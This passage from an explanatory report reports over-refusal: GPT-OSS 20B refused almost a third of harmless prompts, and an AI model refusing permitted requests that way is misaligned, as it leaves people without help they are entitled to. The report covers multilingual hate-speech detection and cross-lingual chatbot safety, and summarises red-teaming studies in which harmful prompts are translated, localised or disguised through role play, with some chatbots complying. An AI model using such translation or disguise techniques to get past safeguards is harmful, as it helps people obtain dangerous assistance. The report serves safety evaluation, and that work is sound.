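The Arabic result is harder to explain. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than German or French at about 3% each, yet the larger model's AUC was 0.78 in German and 0.80 in French. Arabic is also one of PolyGuard's 17 languages, so a shortage of labelled examples can't be the whole reason. The kind of examples may matter more than their number, or the Arabic test sentences may differ from the Arabic in the training data.

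### How far the eleven-language results reach

Developers built the three guard models to judge requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, not remarks about minorities. Sabadin and colleagues gave each sentence to Qwen3Guard as a user's prompt and to PolyGuard as a request with no answer. A sentence that demeans a group is not really a request, so a guard could reasonably handle it differently than a platform's hate-speech classifier would. The test is better evidence of how well these models moderate messages than of how well they protect a chatbot.

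The error rates also apply to difficult sentences, not everyday messages. A guard model that misses 63.4% of implicit hate in Arabic may still catch most slurs and threats, so the developers' high scores and these low ones can both be accurate.

The harmless and hateful cases are not matched pairs and may be about different subjects, so the AUC does not isolate the effect of meaning as cleanly as a comparison of nearly identical sentences would. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so small differences between languages are unreliable. The large gaps in missed hate, however, remained after a statistical check for chance.

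Other limits of the test probably make the systems look better than they are. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so its sentences may be in some models' training data. The sentences are all short and tidy, with no surrounding chat. None of the eleven languages is among the least resourced, so the test doesn't measure how the systems perform in languages with almost no data.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, which develops systems that detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. They argue that the field should define harm by behaviour instead of vocabulary, as Tuteliq does. They disclosed this interest, tested no Tuteliq product and released their code and the output for each case, so others can check the numbers. Existing systems did badly in the test, but this is no evidence that a behavioural system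 would do better.

### Native-speaker tests in Africa and Southeast Asia

Two other groups, with different languages and different models, have tested classifiers on data that native speakers labelled. Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The researchers compared a classifier trained on all 15 languages with GPT-4o, which got 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The table gives F1 for the hateful class only.

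| Language | Trained classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Zulu | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Xhosa | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Somali | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Yoruba | 0.12 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models would probably score higher. Neither approach was better in every language, which is the more lasting result. The Yoruba data contained only 150 hateful tweets, and at least 100 of them went into the test set, which left very few for training the classifier. But the classifier scored 0.80 in Zulu with about as few, so the number of examples does not fully explain the scores.

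The collection also shows why word lists fail even within one country. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When the researchers searched for tweets using hateful and abusive keywords, most of the Hausa tweets they found were neutral, so they had annotators pick out likely abuse first. This gave them enough harmful examples to train a classifier, but it also means the collection can't be used to estimate how often hate occurs or how many false alarms a classifier would raise in ordinary conversation.

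*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English sentence templates, and native speakers corrected the results. Local experts chose the protected groups after consulting each country's laws. The final test contains the 13,579 sentences on which all three native annotators agreed.

The best of the 12 models was OpenAI's o3, since superseded, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. The weakest results were in Tagalog, where Pangea, an open multilingual model whose pretraining had left out the language, scored only 0.54. Tagalog was the hardest of the four languages for eight of the models, but the four highest-scoring models did worst in Thai, so a language's difficulty ranking can depend as much on the model as on the language.

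As in Sabadin and colleagues' results, most models recognised threats and slurs well and did worst on counter-speech. Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned nine open models on labelled social media posts. Scores on counter-speech rose in several languages but stayed below chance for many of the models. In a WhatsApp group, such a model would often flag the member who objects to a forwarded hateful message.

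Local training data helped most where the models had been weakest. Pangea's score in Tagalog rose from 0.54 to 0.68, and that of Google's Gemma in Thai from 0.77 to 0.82. But in Indonesian, the model Ministral fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Ng and colleagues blame the training posts, which had too few hateful examples in some languages and contained much more open abuse than implicit hate or counter-speech. Having native speakers label the posts does not make up for leaving out difficult cases.

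Performance also varied by the group targeted. On a second set of sentences, written by a language model in a more colloquial style, F1 before the extra training was between 0.70 and 0.78 for hate based on religion or ethnicity. It was about 0.55 for disability and 0.52 for people living with HIV. The extra training raised those two scores to 0.68 and 0.65. An average for a whole language would hide these differences, just as an average over languages hides the result for Arabic.

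Muhammad and colleagues do not want anyone to use their African collection for automated removal. Because the risk of false positives is high, they ask that native or near-native speakers review the decisions of any model built on it. A public platform that employs such reviewers can do this, but in an end-to-end encrypted group, the company has no message to show them unless a member reports it.

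## Whether chatbots refuse harmful requests equally across languages

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that chatbots answered harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones, about three times as often by one estimate that Sabadin and colleagues cite. Many researchers took this to mean that safety training, done mostly in English, protects people less when their language has fewer resources.

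Test results from 2026 are more mixed. Some chatbots now refuse harmful requests almost equally in every language tested, others still refuse much less reliably outside English, and a few are most likely to help with harmful requests in English. The results also depend on how researchers count answers from a chatbot that didn't understand the question.

### What one failure rate mixes together

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate the causes of guardrail failure. They used MultiJail, which has 315 English prompts and their translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, for a total of 3,150 prompts. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration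 answered each prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (step-by-step help), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

Suppose a chatbot complies with 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili. The chatbot may have had too little safety training in Swahili, Swahili may be hard for every chatbot, or a few of the prompts may be badly translated. The developer would need a different remedy in each case, but couldn't tell from the 20% figure alone which one to use.

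Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of exam results. Here the pupils are model configurations and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), so 0 becomes 50% and 2.2 becomes 90%.

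| Symbol | What it measures | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How reliably the model answers safely | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) this model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ | Any further difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
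| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

A hypothetical model with θ = 2.2, given ten prompts with α = 1 and β = 0, would fail on 10% of attempts in English.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.8 | 0 |
| τ | 0 on all ten prompts | 2.6 on two prompts, 0 on eight |
| Failure rate by prompt | 20% on all ten | 60% on two, 10% on eight |
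| Overall failure rate | 20% | 20% |

In language A, every prompt has a σ(2.2 − 0.8) = 80% chance of a safe answer. In language B, the chance falls to σ(2.2 − 2.6) = 40% on two prompts and stays at 90% on the rest. The developer should add safety training in language A, but in language B should start by reading the two prompts, which may be mistranslated. The developer could not tell from one model's results whether the 0.8 in language A belonged to γ or to δ. It would belong to γ if other models also did worse in that language.

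The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ changes no prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise in the answers. But in simulations designed to resemble the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were prompts whose difficulty changed with the language.

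The formula did well at predicting answers left out of the analysis, with an AUC of 0.94. When the researchers left out a whole language, the AUC was still 0.875. For an unfamiliar family of models, however, a simple table of how often other models failed on the same prompt in the same language did slightly better than the formula (0.86 against 0.83).

### Models that were least safe in English

English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. GPT models followed the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. This finding appears in the raw failure rates as well as the formula's results, so it doesn't depend on the choice of anchors.

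The figure of 22 overstates the breadth of the evidence, because configurations of the same model tend to behave alike. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. DeepSeek failed on only about 3% of attempts overall, so its English disadvantage involves few answers. Grok's disadvantage is much larger, with a failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The Grok versions that answer without reasoning first failed on 35.4% of attempts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while those that reason first failed on 10.0% and 6.8%, so reasoning made more difference than language.

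Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, another ten-language set. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that XSafety was built by translating existing prompts with Google Translate and paying professional translators to proofread them twice. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but the group had gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight of Grok's. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the reversal is not specific to Grok on MultiJail. It also suggests that a model's least safe language can change with the prompts, so generalising that Grok is less safe in English is riskier than the first test implied.

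This data partly supports the older belief. Among prompts that were not anchors, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a τ larger than the language's general effect, compared with between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a prompt in one run and helped with it in another. If a model gives harmful help in two runs out of ten, a single-run test would miss it 80% of the time. Single-run tests are therefore least reliable in low-resource languages, which were the main concern of the early studies.

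### Refusing or failing to understand

A low failure rate in Bengali would not show that a chatbot refuses harmful requests if it had not understood them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a test that counts reproducing song lyrics as a violation. The open model Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English lyrics on request but could not do so in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

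Zhang and colleagues checked for incomprehension in Grok, the only family in which they saw signs of it. They used a second AI model to flag answers showing that Grok had not understood the language. It flagged 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, ranging from 0.7% in Bengali to 4.0% in Javanese. Leaving these answers out changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate stayed at least six points above the rates in the other three languages. Incomprehension could explain the whole gap between English and Bengali only if about 44% of Grok's Bengali answers were failures to understand. The researchers also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

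The check counted any answer that engaged with the topic as understanding, so it would have missed subtler confusion. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a broader category, "deflected", for answers that neither refused nor did what the prompt asked, usually because the model had misunderstood it. The prompts cover English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. Each cell gives the share of answers for English, then for the African languages.

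| Model | Harmful | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% / 23.5% | 79.0% / 60.7% | 4.5% / 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% / 9.3% | 90.7% / 83.1% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
| Grok 4 | 23.1% / 9.0% | 72.1% / 78.7% | 4.8% / 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% / 11.6% | 78.7% / 78.1% | 3.4% / 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% / 2.4% | 76.0% / 53.6% | 21.9% / 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% / 32.6% | 81.0% / 43.4% | 5.0% / 24.0% |

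Grok again gave more harmful answers in English than in the African languages, this time with different prompts and a different AI judge. Grok 4.3 refused equally often in English and in the African languages, but in the African languages its rate of harmful answers was 6.3 points lower and its rate of deflections 6.9 points higher. It was therefore apparently no more cautious in those languages, but more likely to give answers that didn't address the request. Grok 4 both refused and deflected more often in the African languages.

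The comparison is less fair to GPT-5.2 than to the others, because Akinode and colleagues used that model to remove some prompts that were too easy to refuse.

Native speakers can judge comprehension better than an AI model can. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators per language to score harm and comprehension separately in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The results cover about 120 answers for each model in each language.

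| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 74% | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |

Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful answers of any model in Yoruba, but it refused only 1% of the prompts and understood only 8%. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3 understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 28%, more than twice its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the prompts and still gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, so a low rate of harmful answers in a low-resource language is not always a sign that the model misunderstood the prompts.

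Some of the comprehension scores are doubtful. It isn't credible that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English prompts. It refused 47% of them, and the annotators may have counted many of those refusals as failures to understand. They clearly didn't do this for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts but scored 98% for comprehension.

Cutting answers short can make a model look safer. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a test that stopped every answer after 768 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Text in other scripts takes more tokens than English for the same content, so more of the answers in those scripts ended before the useful details, and the judge scored them as less harmful.

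### Newer models and open models

The models in Zhang and colleagues' study, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, were already old when it appeared in May 2026, and most were their makers' cheaper versions. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ten African languages in October 2026. An AI judge scored how well each answer handled the risk, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 32.2 and 76.0.

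The gap had almost disappeared in the best model, and neither of the two newer commercial models did worse in English. But the judge was another GPT-5.6 model, and its ratings may have been biased towards its own family. Azime and colleagues did not include Grok in this part of the study, so their results don't show whether Grok's reversal persists in newer versions. They also found that many answers from weaker models gave no help only because the writing was broken or incomplete. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that a test that looks only for refusals could count it as safety.

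The strongest commercial models can be difficult to test because the company's own filter may block a prompt before the model answers. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because the filters blocked every prompt. This protects people using those services, but it doesn't show how the models would have responded. Most of the other models were slightly less safe in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese than in English, even though all three are well-resourced languages. On a scale where 1 means the model always refused, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English, and its four-language average of 0.53 implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. DeepSeek's two models were slightly safer outside English, and Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and outside it.

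Open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filter, vary even more. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took 200 harmful English prompts from the HarmBench collection and produced versions in 59 other languages. They replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with placeholders, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with other harmful terms. For the "localised" versions, they used real groups, institutions or events from the country concerned. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model complied with, then the share of similarly worded harmless prompts it refused.

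| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

An English test would rank Olmo first and Llama last, although Llama did much better than Olmo on the translated prompts. GPT-OSS hardly ever helped with anything harmful, but it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The translated prompts also contain different harmful terms, so differences between the first two columns may not be due to language alone.

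A model can be less safe in English than in other languages on one test and safer in English on another. Llama 3.3 was less safe in English here, but Anyanwu and colleagues found it less safe in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Gemma 4 was safer in translation than in English on HarmBench, but less safe in translation on a second set of prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues used. Whether a model is less safe in English therefore depends on the prompts, the other languages and the judge, as well as on the model.

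### Translated and localised prompts

All the prompts in MultiJail were first written in English. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.10 between translation quality and τ, so quality explained roughly 1% of the differences in τ. But even a severe problem explains little of the overall variation if it is rare, so poor translations can still badly distort individual results. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car, and in Chinese, a prompt about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it.

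The car question accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues report that theft had the largest gaps of any type of harm, but that ranking depends heavily on this one faulty prompt. They suggest that models transfer physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones, which may still be true.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found noticeable or serious problems in 11%. Some of the English prompts were also poor tests, because a chatbot that refused a harmless request would score as safe. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from someone who wanted to stop criminals using their credit card.

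Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference between languages cannot be explained only by English-written prompts working best in English, because GPT models looked worse in Swahili and Javanese on the same prompts.

Elaborate prompts do seem to become somewhat less effective when translated. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had native Korean speakers translate 1,235 prompts about security threats and adapt those with American details to Korean places and institutions. Models generally produced less harmful content in Korean. Many of the prompts used role play or other disguises, and when the researchers removed these and asked directly, the difference shrank in commercial models and reversed in open ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports a similar pattern for two small open models. They refused disguised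 requests more often in Bengali and Hindi than in English, by up to 41 points, but gave more harmful answers to direct requests outside English. The weakening of elaborate prompts in translation is unlikely to explain Grok's results on MultiJail, because the examples Zhang and colleagues print are short, direct questions.

Adding local details to a prompt affects which harmful requests succeed more than how many succeed. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, most models complied with harmful requests less often when the prompts included local details. But when the wording was otherwise the same, the requests that succeeded with local details and those that succeeded with generic ones overlapped by less than half. A test made only of translations would have missed many of the failures that occurred with local details.

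None of these studies shows whether the English reversal would hold for prompts that people wrote in their own languages. The prompts in TukaBench, AfriGuard and the Korean test were also first written in English, then revised by native speakers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) mentions one collection, Aya Red-teaming, that people wrote directly in eight languages. Prompts written separately in each language are more realistic but harder to compare, because a higher refusal rate in Hindi could mean that the Hindi writers asked for more harmful things. Zhang and colleagues know of no test that is both written by native speakers and matched across languages.

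### How far to trust the AI judges

AI judges may misread answers in low-resource languages, where researchers most need reliable grades. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge, and two of them checked 300 of its verdicts. They agreed with it on whether the answer was safe in 93% and 97% of cases, but they relied on Google Translate for most of the languages, with help from native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. When the team compared GPT-5.2 with two other AI judges, the disagreement rate was 16% in Javanese and 9.5% in English.

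Changing the judge also changed the scores. GPT-4o Mini's failure rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as judge and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of two or three points between languages could therefore come from the judge. Grok's gap of nearly ten points between English and Bengali is harder to explain that way. Akinode and colleagues found that their judge agreed less with human annotators in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts. Some of the judges that Azime and colleagues tried blocked the unsafe prompts they were supposed to grade.

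### Recognising harm without refusing it

Open models that still show the older pattern seem to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages but often fail to refuse them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the models compute internally while reading a prompt. It could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages.

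*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports much the same result in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Harmful prompts in these languages usually produced less than a tenth of the internal refusal signal that they produced in English, even though the models represented the prompts' meaning. Neither study explains why Grok is less safe in English, and Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation either.

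If the models already recognise the harm, training should be able to strengthen their refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small open models on their translated and localised prompts. Harmful compliance fell from 10.3% to 1.4% in Apertus 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo 3 7B, and it also fell in languages left out of the training. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.3% to 6.3% in Apertus but rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in Olmo.

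## Mixed languages and romanised script, written and spoken

The three guard models in the eleven-language test were barely better than chance at separating implicit hate from harmless sentences in romanised Hindi. That test did not cover speech or sentences that mix languages, both common in WhatsApp groups. Newer studies have started to test both, though rarely together.

### Why classifiers misread ordinary words

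The table shows a harmless question, "How should I ask for help?", in three forms of Bangla, a language with roughly 250 million speakers. The first two come from a longer example in *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026). The third is the kind of sentence a Bangla speaker might type in a chat.

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanised | Kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
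| Romanised and mixed with English | Kibhabe help chaibo? |

A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word such as "help" is usually one token, but a model might split "sohayota", its Bangla equivalent, into "so", "hay" and "ota". Those pieces also occur in unrelated English words. The model can learn that together they mean "help", but only if the sequence appears often enough in its training data.

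Indian languages often take several tokens per word even in their own scripts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an average of 3.06 tokens per word in Bangla and 4.97 in Malayalam, which fell to 2.14 and 2.77 after the model's developers added Indian vocabulary. Mixing languages can raise the count further. *BHARATI* (2026) cites earlier work in which vocabularies built from single-language text split mixed text into substantially more tokens than vocabularies built from mixed text.

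Like romanised Hindi, romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, so a model that recognises "kibhabe" ("how") may not recognise "kivabe". Romanisation also loses some distinctions, because several Bangla consonants become "s" and long and short vowels look the same. Kabir and colleagues suspect this is why models sometimes answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

Finally, training data for a single language seldom includes text that mixes it with another. A classifier trained on English may recognise English insults but miss the same abuse in romanised Hindi. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that an English toxicity classifier flagged 98.5% of abusive Hindi-English posts with English profanity but only 6.7% of those with romanised slurs.

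### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues gathered 10,245 prompts from six existing collections and labelled each one safe, offensive, harmful or severe. Software then produced a romanised copy of each prompt and a copy mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The test set contains 2,049 prompts, 698 of them safe. The researchers tested six language models, three guard models and their own small classifier, also called BanglaShield, which they had trained on 7,172 other prompts from the same collections.

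On average, the six language models chose the right label for 48.5% of prompts in Bangla script, 46.7% of mixed prompts and 43.2% of romanised ones. BanglaShield scored 88.9%, 89.4% and 85.9%. The next table leaves out the degree of harm so that it can include the guard models. Each cell gives the share of unsafe prompts missed, then the share of safe prompts flagged.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
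|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% / 1.1% | 37.7% / 2.0% | 54.4% / 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% / 0.4% | 47.3% / 1.4% | 49.1% / 0.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.4% / 0.6% | 58.0% / 0.7% | 87.8% / 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% / 1.0% | 60.1% / 1.0% | 51.8% / 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% / 2.3% | 35.2% / 2.4% | 60.4% / 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% / 10.6% | 32.3% / 9.9% | 62.9% / 4.7% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% / 2% | 1.0% / 2% | 0.4% / 3% |

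(Kabir and colleagues do not report the share of safe prompts that BanglaShield flagged. The figures here follow from its F1 on safe prompts.)

Romanisation raised the average miss rate of the six language models from 47.0% to 63.4%. It also roughly doubled the miss rates of the guard models PolyGuard and IndicGuard, which was built for Indian languages. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts in romanised Bangla, but it flagged almost a fifth of the safe ones. Gemma 4's miss rate hardly changed, so romanisation does not always make detection much worse.

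The increases are more reliable than the absolute levels. Kabir and colleagues assigned the labels by rule, without reading each prompt again. For example, they labelled every prompt in one collection's mental-health category as harmful. The language models also received only the names of the four labels, not their definitions. Some of the "misses" in Bangla script may therefore have been reasonable judgements. But a doubtful label is equally doubtful in all three forms, so it cannot easily explain why a system missed more prompts after romanisation.

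The mixed prompts are weaker evidence, because software swapped individual words and nobody checked the results. The harmless question above, which mentions a seller in its full version, became "seller কাছে কীভাবে for চাইব?", with "for" in place of "help". Another prompt asked how to discourage cancer patients from having treatment. The software replaced "discourage" with the Hindi word for "treatment", which removed the harmful part, but the prompt kept its "harmful" label. The software also left the remaining Bangla words in Bangla script, so the study never tested text that is both romanised and mixed, like the third sentence in the first table.

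### What the harmless prompts covered

The researchers made 576 of the 698 safe test prompts by using templates to turn negative product reviews into customer-service questions. The language models classified about 99% of these as safe in every form, and BanglaShield classified all of them as safe. These prompts are useful for checking that a complaining tone does not set off a classifier, but they don't look much like harmful requests, so they are a weak test of whether it can tell harmful requests from similar safe ones.

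All of BanglaShield's false alarms must therefore have come from the other 122 safe prompts, some of which are deliberately ambiguous. It flagged about 14% of these in Bangla script and 19% in romanised form. Those false alarms are still worth accepting because the system misses so few harmful prompts, but the overall false-positive rate of 2% or 3% makes it look more precise than it would be on difficult messages.

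BanglaShield also had the advantage of training on the same collections. Most of the safety prompts were translated or adapted from English. Only one collection, with 108 test prompts, was written in Bangla from court records and news reports. The language models chose the right label for 9.0% of these prompts on average, compared with 84.3% for BanglaShield. This shows that a small classifier can learn local harms from local examples, but it doesn't show that the classifier would recognise kinds of harm missing from its training data.

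### Harmful answers and misunderstood prompts

Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts. Average harmful compliance was almost the same in Bangla script (35.8%) and romanised Bangla (34.0%), but some models' rates changed in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44.2% to 53.0%, while that of Cohere's Command A+ fell from 32.0% to 17.8%.

When prompts were offensive but deserved a useful answer, Command A+ handled only 25.2% of them appropriately in romanised Bangla, compared with 71.0% in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the model often failed to understand the romanised text, so it had probably not become more careful. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports a similar effect with oddly spaced Bangla, which made models repeat fewer derogatory words only because it confused them.

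### How much training on all three forms helped

To find out which training data mattered, Kabir and colleagues trained versions of their classifier on one form at a time. Each version started from MuRIL, Google's language model for Indian languages. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the four labels' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
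| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Adding the other two forms to a training set of only Bangla script raised the classifier's score on romanised text by 45 points. Most of that gain came from the romanised examples, since a classifier trained only on those scored 80.2.

All four versions in the experiment split words in the same way, so splitting alone cannot explain a score of 39.4. The lack of labelled romanised examples mattered far more. MuRIL's pretraining data included romanised text, but that was not enough for the model to apply what it had learned about harm in one script to the other.

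A developer with labelled data in Bangla script can produce romanised copies automatically, so this improvement is inexpensive. The score on real chats would probably be below 84.4, because the same program romanised both the training and the test prompts, and people's spelling varies much more than the program's.

### Transcribing mixed speech

A text classifier can only judge a voice note after speech recognition software has transcribed it. The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

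word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of threats when the transcript preserves the threatening words, and 10% when it doesn't. If the transcript preserves them in a share *q* of threatening voice notes, then

recall = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

With the same classifier, the system catches 86% of threats at *q* = 0.95 and 50% at *q* = 0.5. *q* cannot be calculated from the word error rate, because that rate counts a lost "um" and a lost "kill" equally.

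Transcription error rates for mixed African speech are high. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of mixed speech in 16 African languages and varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts, and tested five systems on 12 of them. The best, Sahara V2.5, had an average word error rate of 35.9%, and the others ranged from 51.5% to 59.9%. Intron Health, where the researchers work, makes Sahara. The researchers gave every system the main language of each clip, which a moderation system would often have to guess.

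Some transcription errors removed just the words mixed in from another language. One system transcribed a Swahili speaker's comments about "plaster work" as a fluent Swahili sentence that left out the English phrase all three times. A moderator reading the transcript would see no sign that anything was missing.

Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 transcription systems on 2,000 recordings that mixed English and Yoruba. Eight of the systems got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong, but they got at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words wrong. A threat spoken in Yoruba would therefore rarely reach the classifier intact. The two best systems had overall word error rates of about 66%, which hides how little of the Yoruba they transcribed correctly.

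This failure is not inherent to Yoruba. Sahara V2.5 had an overall word error rate of 45.5% on the Yoruba clips in AfriSwitch, and even the general-purpose systems had lower error rates there than if they had got every Yoruba word wrong. The recordings differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, Ashungafac and colleagues are probably right that training on African speech matters more than a model's size or the number of languages it officially supports. One system in their test covers more than 1,600 languages but had an error rate of 85% in Luganda.

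### Synthetic training and real conversation

Recordings of mixed speech are expensive to collect and transcribe, so developers often train on synthetic speech. Paudel (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR*, tested how well this prepares a system for spontaneous conversation. Paudel trained a speech recognition model on less than an hour of synthetic speech mixing Nepali and English, then evaluated it on 10,214 clips from Nepali podcasts.

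| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech held out from training | Not reported | 2.00% |
| Real podcasts | 23.40% | 21.52% |
| Real podcasts, near a change of language | 35.89% | 28.77% |

These are mixed error rates, which count wrong words in English but wrong characters in Nepali. The word error rate for the podcast transcripts was still 32.2% after training.

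Training on synthetic speech helped, especially where speakers changed language. But testing only on synthetic speech would have underestimated the real error rate by more than a factor of ten. The synthetic test clips shared their style and voices with the training data, while the podcasts had laughter, background noise and people talking over one another. Podcast guests usually speak into a good microphone, so voice notes from a busy street could be even harder.

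A correctly recognised word can still cause problems for a classifier if it is transcribed in an unexpected script. The transcription model sometimes wrote English words in Nepali script, such as "dollar" as डलर and "YouTube" as युट्युब. A person can still read these, but a list of English keywords would miss them. A second round of training aimed partly at this problem changed only 173 of the 10,214 transcripts.

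### Judging the sound directly

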